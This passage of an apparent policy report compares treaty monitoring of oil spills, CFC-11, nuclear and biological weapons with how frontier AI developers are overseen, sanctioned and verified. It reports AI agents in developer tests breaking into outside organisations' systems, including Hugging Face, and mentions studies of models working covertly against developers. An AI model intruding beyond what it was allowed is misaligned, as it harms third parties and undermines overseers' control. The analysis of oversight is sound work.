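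However, they do nothing about bilge water, the oily waste that collects at the bottom of a ship. The European Union has used satellites to look for bilge water discharges since 2007. Lighthouse Reports' *Europe’s Black Seas*, an investigation by journalists, estimated that ships still release oil into European waters about 3,000 times a year. An article from the Rainforest Journalism Fund describes a worldwide study of satellite images from 2014 to 2019, which traced 20 per cent of slicks, or 90,411, to ships.

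Satellites can detect these discharges, but states often don't investigate. An audit reported in the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List found that the European system had flagged 7,731 possible spills in 2022 and 2023. Member states checked 44 per cent of the alerts, and Portugal checked only 2 per cent of its 570. Some neglect is understandable because many alerts are false alarms. According to the European Maritime Safety Agency's data release *CleanSeaNet* (2024, updated June 2026), a slick may turn out to be sewage, an algal bloom or a legal discharge. Sending a boat costs money, and the slick may have gone by the time it arrives, so each state still has a reason to leave the checking to others.

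### Reading the air for CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol comes closer than most treaties to Ostrom's graduated sanctions. In the early 1990s, its members agreed on a procedure for handling breaches. Another government, the treaty's secretariat or the offender itself can bring a case to a committee of ten member states, which looks for a friendly solution and reports to all the parties. The parties can then offer assistance, issue a caution or suspend the offender's rights under the treaty, including its rights to trade in the controlled chemicals and to receive funds.

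In 1995 Russia and several neighbours told the other parties that they would miss the deadline for giving up these chemicals. The parties agreed a timetable with Russia, restricted its exports of the chemicals and supported outside funding to convert its factories. Russia ended production a few years late. The case supports Chayes and Chayes on the value of help, because a country that expected only punishment would have had less reason to come forward. The help was also conditional, which gave Russia a reason to keep to the timetable.

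The procedure relies mainly on figures that governments report about themselves, and these miss what a government does not know or chooses to hide. By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, a gas that factories used to make insulating foam. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012, although no country had reported any new production.

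The global average concentration of CFC-11 can show that somebody is emitting too much, but not who. Scientists traced the source with stations in South Korea and on a Japanese island that measured the gas every few hours. Readings rose when the wind came from a region with high emissions, and weather models let the researchers trace the air's earlier path. Matthew Rigby and colleagues concluded in 2019 that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Meanwhile, investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who openly admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap.

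China denied that illegal production was so large, but it inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to roughly their earlier level, according to two further studies in 2021. The parties never formally found China in breach.

Exposure therefore ended most of the cheating without sanctions from the treaty's members. This is good evidence for the managerial view, but only for cases where the offenders are private firms and the government has little to gain by protecting them. Foam makers already had legal substitutes, so China lost little by giving up CFC-11 again. A government that had ordered the production might have reacted differently to the same measurements.

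Detection was also slow and partly lucky. The emissions had been rising for about five years before scientists reported them, and the stations happened to lie downwind. Eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, leaving much of it unexplained. Much of the world, including large parts of India, Africa and South America, had no comparable stations nearby. The parties have since discussed how to fill these gaps, and their next four-yearly scientific assessment is due in 2026. Until the network grows, air samples will keep showing total emissions but often not the country they came from.

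### Inspectors and the sites nobody declared

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they do not turn civil material into bombs. Each state declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check its records against what they can count, weigh and sample. They add the material that entered a plant to its starting stock, subtract what left, and compare the result with what remains. They use cameras and seals to monitor the material between visits.

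Inspectors can simply count fuel rods, but in a plant that handles plutonium in liquids and powders, every measurement has an error. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and each month's balance has a typical error of 1 per cent, or about 6.7 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. If inspectors raise an alarm only when the missing amount is at least twice the typical error, they will catch a theft of 8 kilograms in one month about 21 per cent of the time. They will also raise a false alarm in about one honest year out of four. If they raise it at one typical error, they will catch 58 per cent of such thefts, but they will raise a false alarm in about one honest month out of six. Better arithmetic cannot remove this trade-off between false alarms and missed violations, which is why cameras and seals matter so much.

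Accounting of this kind also covers only what a state declares. Iraq was a member of the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre near Baghdad and found the declared fuel in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for years, partly in other buildings at the same centre. Chayes and Chayes note that Iraq had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where governments were supposedly best able to control exports.

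They also suggest that Iraq's repeated retreats in its confrontations with the inspectors were an example of successful persuasion. This is weak evidence of what argument achieves on its own, because Iraq had just lost a war, was under severe economic sanctions and faced a threat of further bombing.

The IAEA responded by asking states for more access. The Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997, obliges a state that accepts it to declare much more, including uranium mines, research without nuclear material and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit some places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can also swab surfaces for particles of enriched uranium, which are hard to remove completely. The aim changed from accounting for declared material to checking that states had declared everything. More than 140 states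 have brought such a protocol into force, but it remains voluntary, and a state with something to hide has the most reason to refuse it.

Inspectors still rely partly on intelligence and informants to know where to look. Dai mentions that the IAEA can make special inspections as well as routine ones. In 1993 it demanded access to two suspected waste sites in North Korea, based partly on American satellite photographs. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. A treaty that members can leave has the same limit as a village fine, because nobody can enforce a penalty if the offender would rather leave than accept it.

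Iran shows how the system works when a state stays in the treaty and resists. In 2002 an exile group revealed an undeclared Iranian enrichment site at Natanz, and inspectors spent much of the next two decades trying to establish what else Iran had done. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

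The board based its finding on evidence that the agency had gathered over years, so the monitoring had worked fairly well. The punishment came from states outside the agency that had their own reasons to attack, and after it the inspectors could see less than before. Ostrom's principle that monitors should answer to the users holds loosely, since the board consists of member states. Nothing in the system resembles her graduated sanctions, because the permanent members of the Security Council can veto any penalty, and what a state suffers depends heavily on its allies.

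### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation of itself.

The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to make vaccines and medicines and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this the following year, but some American scientists found the Soviet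 explanation plausible, and outsiders could not inspect the site. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a study showing that nearly all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

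Outsiders therefore remained uncertain about a programme of this size for more than fifteen years, until a defector exposed it. Air samples or port inspections would not have helped. Counting material would not have worked either, because a bacterium that divides every half-hour multiplies about a million times in ten hours. With enough food, a milligram can grow into a kilogram overnight, so an inspector who finds every recorded vial in its place learns almost nothing. Checking the equipment is no more useful, because the same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons.

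Inspectors would also raise many false alarms. Suppose the world has 5,000 laboratories and factories that could make such weapons, and five of them do. If inspectors checked every site, flagging nine out of ten guilty ones and wrongly flagging one innocent site in fifty, they would raise about 100 false alarms and four or five true ones. An accused company would have to open its records to clear itself, and might lose commercial secrets. The United States made a similar argument in 2001 when it rejected a draft inspection agreement after more than six years of negotiation. It said the system would miss determined cheats and put biodefence work and business secrets at risk.

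Supporters of inspections can reply that a system can be useful without catching every cheat. Several visits to the same site, together with tips from staff, would give better evidence than any single visit, much as repeated offences reveal an opportunist in a village. Inspectors might also have noticed visible signs at a place like Biopreparat, such as military guards around a vaccine plant, that a government would have struggled to explain. Visits began in 1992 under an agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States, but they broke down within a few years over access to Russian military sites, which have never opened to outside inspectors.

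States have accepted the uncertainty partly because many of them gave up little by joining the treaty. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before the convention existed, after advisers told him that such weapons had limited military value. The United States therefore lost little by signing without inspections, and it did not restart its programme when the Soviet one came to light. In the terms of Downs and colleagues, the ban was shallow for the United States but deep for the Soviet Union, which wanted the weapons and broke it. The American response resembles the tolerance that Ostrom saw in villages more than a trigger strategy. But a country that valued these weapons could not safely be so relaxed about a rival's programme.

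Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly reports on their laboratories and outbreaks since the late 1980s, but only about half submit them, and nobody checks whether they are accurate. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including by reconsidering verification. The group aimed to finish by the end of 2025 but had not agreed on a system by then. In September 2025 President Trump promised the UN General Assembly an American-led effort to enforce the convention with an AI-based verification system, but did not explain how it would work. The next full review of the convention must take place by 2027.

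## How AI developers watch and sanction one another

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have barely agreed on what they will not do, unlike the members of the Biological Weapons Convention. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to say what level of risk it would not tolerate, and not to develop or release a model that it could not keep below that level. But each company sets its own level, and nobody is responsible for checking compliance. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and several competitors signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Both agreements are voluntary.

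Competition law is one obstacle to firmer coordination, because companies that agree to slow down together may look like a cartel. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a direct interest in what the law allows.

AI developers' rules are mostly company safety policies, which each company writes, interprets and amends for itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and rates these policies the weakest in design, although they govern the most capable systems. The ratings are one person's judgement, but probably no commons in this report let each user rewrite his own rule.

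### A promise that depends on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was a set of if-then promises. If a model became capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, for instance, the company would put stricter safeguards in place before going further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

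On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause, giving several reasons (Anthropic, 2026). Its staff often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer claim that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available before it ended. The American government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness. Some of the safeguards for later models were more than any single company could provide. RAND, a research institute, had described its strictest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

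Another reason is a collective action problem. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic says that if one developer paused while the rest went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Only this reason makes the promise depend on rivals, since doubtful tests and impossible safeguards would trouble Anthropic just as much if every competitor kept its word.

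Critics disagree about how much the company gave up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. Others saw a breach of faith. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the old policy bound the company like Odysseus to the mast. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider all laboratories' safety commitments worthless, and he asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. This worry fits Levi's account, since one visible defection gives others a reason to defect.

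Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before it had lost anything by pausing alone. That was more honest than keeping a pledge it expected to break, but it also showed how little the pledge had bound it. Under the policy, the chief executive and one senior officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust set up to oversee the company's mission. Anthropic can therefore change its own rules, whereas the taxpayers in Levi's account cannot amend the tax code when they begin to suspect their neighbours of not paying.

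Anthropic replaced the pause with conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will match them, delaying if necessary. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly match, it will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay. In the most awkward case, where at least one serious competitor is careless or its conduct is unclear, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

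The second condition is hard to meet. Suppose four rivals have such models, each has strong safety measures with a probability of 80 per cent, and Anthropic can confirm a rival's good conduct only half the time. Anthropic would then have strong evidence about all four in fewer than three cases out of a hundred. If it could always confirm good conduct, the chance would rise to 41 per cent. If every rival behaved well but monitoring did not improve, the chance would be only 6 per cent. In this example, better monitoring would make the promise far more likely to take effect than better behaviour would. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will lack the information to know which of its scenarios applies.

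Ostrom's conditional cooperators keep cooperating as long as enough others do. But a developer that promises to be cautious only if all the others are may suspend its promise because of a single one that isn't. If every developer set this condition, all being cautious and all rushing would both be stable outcomes, and no company would have promised to be cautious first.

The best argument for moving first is historical. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) examined fifty older safety mechanisms, from football referees to the halts that stock exchanges impose when prices move too fast, and found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Like Ostrom's sample of long-lived villages, theirs probably leaves out failures, in this case first moves that nobody copied.

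### A delay that outsiders could not see

In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its rivals. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. These steps are some evidence against the outsiders who, according to Mowshowitz, expected that the new policy would not interfere much with business.

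*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, asks how anyone outside the company would know that the delay had happened. Nobody outside had seen the original date, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough for training to begin. Meanwhile, it had released new models on 22 September and 9 November. Its shares, which had started trading on 19 November, rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement. The post acknowledges that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought.

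This objection is strong but slightly overstated. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the blogger accepts that the company probably did delay something. Outside evaluators had also been working inside Anthropic since October and might well notice whether a large training run had begun. But a rival wanting to match the delay would still have to trust Anthropic about both dates.

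### Rivals, evaluators and employees

AI developers may have a reason to monitor one another, because they gain from exposing a competitor. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic's testers found that two OpenAI models helped too readily with dangerous requests. OpenAI's testers found that Anthropic's models did worse than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting some attempts to get round their safeguards. This was mutual monitoring, but it covered only how finished models behaved, so it could not show whether either company was following its safety policy before release, when most of the important decisions are made.

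Those tests led to no penalty. Anthropic did sanction OpenAI that summer, but for breaking its commercial terms of use. Wired reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its Claude models but still allowed access for safety testing. When OpenAI's agents later broke into another company's systems, Amodei urged every developer to act as if the incident had happened to them, and warned against dismissing it as one company's failure. Anthropic had by then disclosed similar, less severe incidents of its own. Ostrom observed that people who set penalties are often lenient because they may need leniency themselves, and the same motive would explain a rival's restraint here.

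Outside evaluators have gained much more access. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots. In 2025 METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic and received unpublished evidence from internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release, but only with the developers' consent.

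In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check whether the company kept its commitments and report incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same, and the two companies have kept the promise in different ways.

| | Anthropic with METR, from October 2026 | OpenAI's pilot, from November 2026 |
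|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR employees | Staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Scope | Access roughly equal to that of the company's own risk teams | Specific questions for each organisation |
| Out of reach | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | The internal messaging system, according to a critic |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | Public reports to follow, with disclosure periods |

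The terms in the first column come from *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. They do not apply to every evaluator at Anthropic. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological part of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

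ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo studies whether OpenAI's models could work covertly against their developers' intentions, and that METR looks at the company's largest training run of a certain kind. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal tests for deception and manipulation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the access was very narrow. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the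 arrangement.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and its choice of assessors but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The sequence resembles the contribution games, where conditional cooperators match others a little less than fully. Anthropic went first, OpenAI followed within days, and OpenAI's contribution turned out smaller. Still, there might have been no pilot if Anthropic had waited for a binding rule.

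The arrangement differs from Ostrom's fourth principle, in which monitors answer to the users as a group, because Anthropic and OpenAI each choose who examines them. According to Reuters, both companies had also sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. METR now works inside both companies, which makes it the closest thing to a shared monitor, although it is not free to tell one what it learns about the other. It reported raising commitments of about 71 million dollars in the six months to August 2026, which should make it less dependent on any one developer. METR also disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer can point to such episodes as a reason to keep secrets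 from its evaluators.

Employees already know most of what evaluators have to ask about. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, either to the officer who runs the policy or to someone else, and the board receives a quarterly summary. An outside reviewer also checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. But in July 2026 Anthropic stopped guaranteeing that all staff with regular clearance could read its unredacted risk reports, citing the need for secrecy in a growing company. It promised instead to show them to at least 200 employees, so fewer people can compare the public version with the full one.

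Speaking out in public also brings back second-order free riding, since the speaker may lose a salary and friends while everyone else gains the information. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe two cases from September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligent systems. Both objected to the race itself, which company policies permit, so neither needed to allege a breach of any policy.

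### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The most serious incidents of 2026 began during the developers' own tests. AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, got into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

| Developer | When it happened | How it came to light | Rough delay |
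|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, unauthorised traffic | From May 2026 | Engineers saw some of it in May and understood its significance in a July audit | About two months |
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July | About a week |
| Anthropic, several outside organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure and published the results on 30 July | At least three months for the earliest |

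The dates of the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's incident report of August 2026 and press coverage of it, and the April date from Anadolu Agency's report of Anthropic's disclosure. The other details are in Rosenbacke and colleagues' chronology. The victim announced the attack within days, but the developers took months to recognise what their own records contained, although OpenAI's engineers had seen part of the problem as it happened. A monitor who sees a breach without understanding it is in some ways worse off than one who sees nothing, because he may think the matter is closed.

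Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, and later a fourth. If each incident left one transcript, that is about one in 35,000. An outside auditor reading a random 1,000 would have had roughly a 3 per cent chance of finding any of the four. A full search was therefore necessary, and only Anthropic could easily do one. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to look, which is how mutual monitoring should work, although the monitoring here was accidental. Anthropic may have wanted to know whether it had the same problem, or it may have expected somebody to ask.

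ITPro describes a wave of similar admissions after the Hugging Face attack. Victims will not always prompt such admissions, because they can report only what affects them. If a company skips a safety test, trains a model with weaker protections than it promised or ignores an internal warning, nobody outside is harmed at the time, so nobody outside raises an alarm. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the allegations are even roughly right, the public had heard of only a small part of the incidents in the company's records.

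The companies had no agreed rule that these incidents could have broken. The agents may have broken laws against intrusion, and the tests may have fallen short of the companies' own standards, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could accuse the other of violating an agreement. In Ostrom's villages, users learned from a breach whether others were keeping their side of an arrangement. From these incidents, other developers learned mainly that their own systems might be doing the same.

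### From criticism to withdrawal from the market

Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which there must be people who can see what the accused did, demand an explanation, and impose consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration does all three for medical devices, and can order a recall. For frontier AI, the power to impose consequences is spread among several bodies that have little to do with one another.

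| Sanction | Who can impose it | What the developer may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Anyone | Reputation, recruits and customers |
| Criticism for breaking the White House accord | Anyone | Nothing by law |
| Request for documents, or a test of the model | European Commission | Time and secrecy, and a fine for refusing |
| State lawsuit | Attorney general of California, and of New York from 2027 | Civil penalties, usually small for a large company |
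| EU fine | European Commission | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover, or 15 million euros if that is higher |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | European Commission | Sales in the European Union |

Criticism is the sanction that developers face most often. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news summary, reports that in November 2026 the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, attacked Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Criticism sometimes gets results. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. One was about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of a faulty set-up, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from that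 letter, and Amodei answered Calvin at length with his own list of sacrifices made for safety.

Amodei believes that reputation can also reward good conduct. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how, when a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Like gossip at the pub in Teelin Bay, this takes little effort and affects something the target wants. The evidence is Amodei's own account, and his company benefits from the story. The mechanism also depends on recruits being able to see the practice, so it suits published reports better than what happens inside a training run.

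US state laws add modest penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also protects some employees who report serious risks. Developers must say how they use outside assessors, but the law largely lets them decide whether to have an audit. The maximum penalty is a million dollars per violation. If a court treated all 80 of California's alleged incidents as separate violations and imposed the maximum for each, the total would be 80 million dollars, less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in 40 billion a year. The state may rely on other laws with other penalties.

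New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is an unusually clear example of graduated sanctions. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The same company takes in $3 million in about 40 minutes. A fine this small can remind a developer of the rule, as Ostrom thought small fines should, but the developer could also treat it as a price for breaking the rule, as the parents in Haifa seem to have done.

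The EU AI Act comes closer to a system of graduated sanctions. The European Commission can ask a developer for documents, test its model, and then ask it to reduce a risk. If the developer doesn't, the Commission can restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or have it recalled. It may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company, which resembles the jawboning that Chayes and Chayes admired. When setting fines, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the offence. Its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether it will use the heavier sanctions.

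### What the fine is worth

For a company with a turnover of 40 billion euros, a fine of 3 per cent is 1.2 billion euros. If the Commission detects one violation in 20, the expected fine for a violation is 60 million euros, or about 13 hours of turnover.

The gain from cheating can easily be larger than the expected fine. Suppose a new model would add 10 per cent to the company's turnover, or 4 billion euros a year, and the company could release it earlier by skipping a safety requirement. Each day saved would be worth about 11 million euros. If the chance of detection were 5 per cent, the expected fine would equal the gain from releasing the model five and a half days early.

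| Delay that the company avoids | Extra turnover | Detection rate needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 77 million euros | 6% |
| Six weeks | 460 million euros | 38% |
| 90 days | 986 million euros | 82% |
| 120 days | 1.3 billion euros | No rate is high enough |

The six weeks match the delay Anthropic announced in November. By the same reasoning, an honest company that delays this long gives up hundreds of millions of euros and relies on a fine that a cheating company would discount heavily. The table assumes that all the extra turnover is profit and that the Commission always imposes the maximum fine. If half the turnover went on costs, the required detection rates would halve, but a fine below the maximum would raise them.

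The chance of detection will also vary with the kind of offence. The victim of an intrusion may announce it within days, so the chance of discovery may be far above 5 per cent. The low figure suits violations such as skipped tests, which companies commit by choice and which leave no victim to complain. A single fine for both kinds of offence would be too harsh for visible accidents or too weak for hidden shortcuts.

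Market restriction may deter better than the fine. If a quarter of the company's turnover came from the European Union, six weeks off the market would cost it about 1.15 billion euros, nearly as much as the maximum fine. The loss would keep growing until the company fixed the problem. Detaining a tanker worked the same way, but a port inspector can look for a ship's ballast tanks, whereas a regulator has to find out what a developer did before release. Restriction also hurts the company's customers, who may ask the Commission to relent.

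Fines and restrictions may also come too late, after agents have done damage far larger than the fine. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a misaligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. If the damage were $200 billion, a $1.2 billion fine would equal about 0.6 per cent of it. Lawsuits by victims could make the developer pay more, but only until it ran out of money.

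### Whether to go easy on a confession

The case for leniency starts with the fact that developers hold most of the evidence. Suppose a company suspects that its old test records contain a serious violation, which carries a fine of 1.2 billion euros, and outsiders have a 5 per cent chance of discovering it. If the company keeps quiet, its expected fine is 60 million euros. If it searches the records, finds the violation and reports it, the regulator will fine it the full amount unless it offers leniency. A company that cared only about money would not search. To make reporting less expensive than silence, the regulator would have to cut the fine by more than 95 per cent for companies that come forward.

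AI developers made their 2026 admissions when the penalties were small or untested. This is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, because public pressure was also unusually strong. Graduated sanctions would let a regulator learn from a first confessed incident, help the company fix the fault, and reserve heavy penalties for concealed or repeated incidents. The parties to the Montreal Protocol followed the same logic with Russia.

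Aviation has used a version of this since 1976, when NASA began running a scheme that lets American pilots report their own mistakes in confidence. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the regulator has found in violation within the previous five years.

Concealment can also carry a heavier fine than the offence itself, as it did for the sworn members of Raalterwoold. If the fine for a hidden violation were four times the fine for a reported one, a developer would lose less on average by reporting whenever outsiders had more than a 25 per cent chance of finding the violation. If that chance were only 5 per cent, the fine for hiding it would have to be more than 20 times as large, which the EU's cap would rule out unless the fine for a reported violation was tiny.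 So a regulator that rarely detects violations has to be lenient with developers who report their own.

The objection to leniency is that it suits only harm from which people can recover, as in the game models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, concluded that stopping the OpenAI incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. If the next incident could be irreversible, learning from it would come too late, and so would heavy penalties. This favours checks before a model is trained or released, along with the power to stop it at that stage. At present the outside evaluators can warn and publish, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that they cannot stop anything.

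Leniency could also encourage carelessness, because a company that expects forgiveness for whatever it reports has less reason to prevent incidents, particularly if rivals are gaining on it. Such a company might report incidents often and honestly but do little to prevent them. One remedy is to judge the decision instead of the outcome, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend. A company would then be punished for ignoring a warning without a written reason, but not for a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

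The attack on Hugging Face is a difficult case under that test. The economic damage was small, according to Amodei, and nobody was hurt, which favours leniency. OpenAI also published a report and let outsiders investigate. But its engineers had seen unauthorised traffic in May, two months before the attack. They may have ignored a warning, or the traffic may have been a sign that nobody could reasonably have understood. The answer depends on what they knew at the time, and the people best placed to say are current or former OpenAI employees.

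## Proposals for verifying agreements on AI

Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party check whether another is keeping an agreement. States have not yet agreed on any limits on AI that inspectors could check, so work on verification consists of designs, laboratory research and a few small trials. Most of the designs start from hardware, because tens of thousands of specialised chips are far harder to hide than an algorithm or a test result.

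### What a rival can see from outside

Training the largest AI models takes huge buildings and a lot of electricity. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that by 2030 the biggest training run could need a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Satellites can photograph such a site, and infrared images show its heat. Chip purchases are also traceable, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. According to Belfield, many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide, while equipment under nuclear export controls comes from between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

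A rival can also test any model that a developer releases. But a dishonest developer might recognise the tester's questions or internet address and supply a tamer version, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper. Public testing also cannot cover models that a company or an army uses only internally.

Smaller projects are much harder to spot. If each chip needs about a kilowatt, including cooling, a cluster of 5,000 draws 5 megawatts, which is a thousandth of Belfield's figure and no more than many factories use. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over several smaller sites. Better algorithms leave no physical trace and reduce the number of chips a dangerous model requires. Even a rival that knows where a data centre is cannot tell from outside whether the chips are training a medical model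 or a cyberweapon, since both need the same hardware.

### Counting chips and re-running the training

The most influential proposal for inspections comes from Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, adapts the idea of nuclear accounting to computation. Inspectors would account for the chips and then for the work the chips had done. The scheme relies on a model's weights, the numbers that training gradually adjusts.

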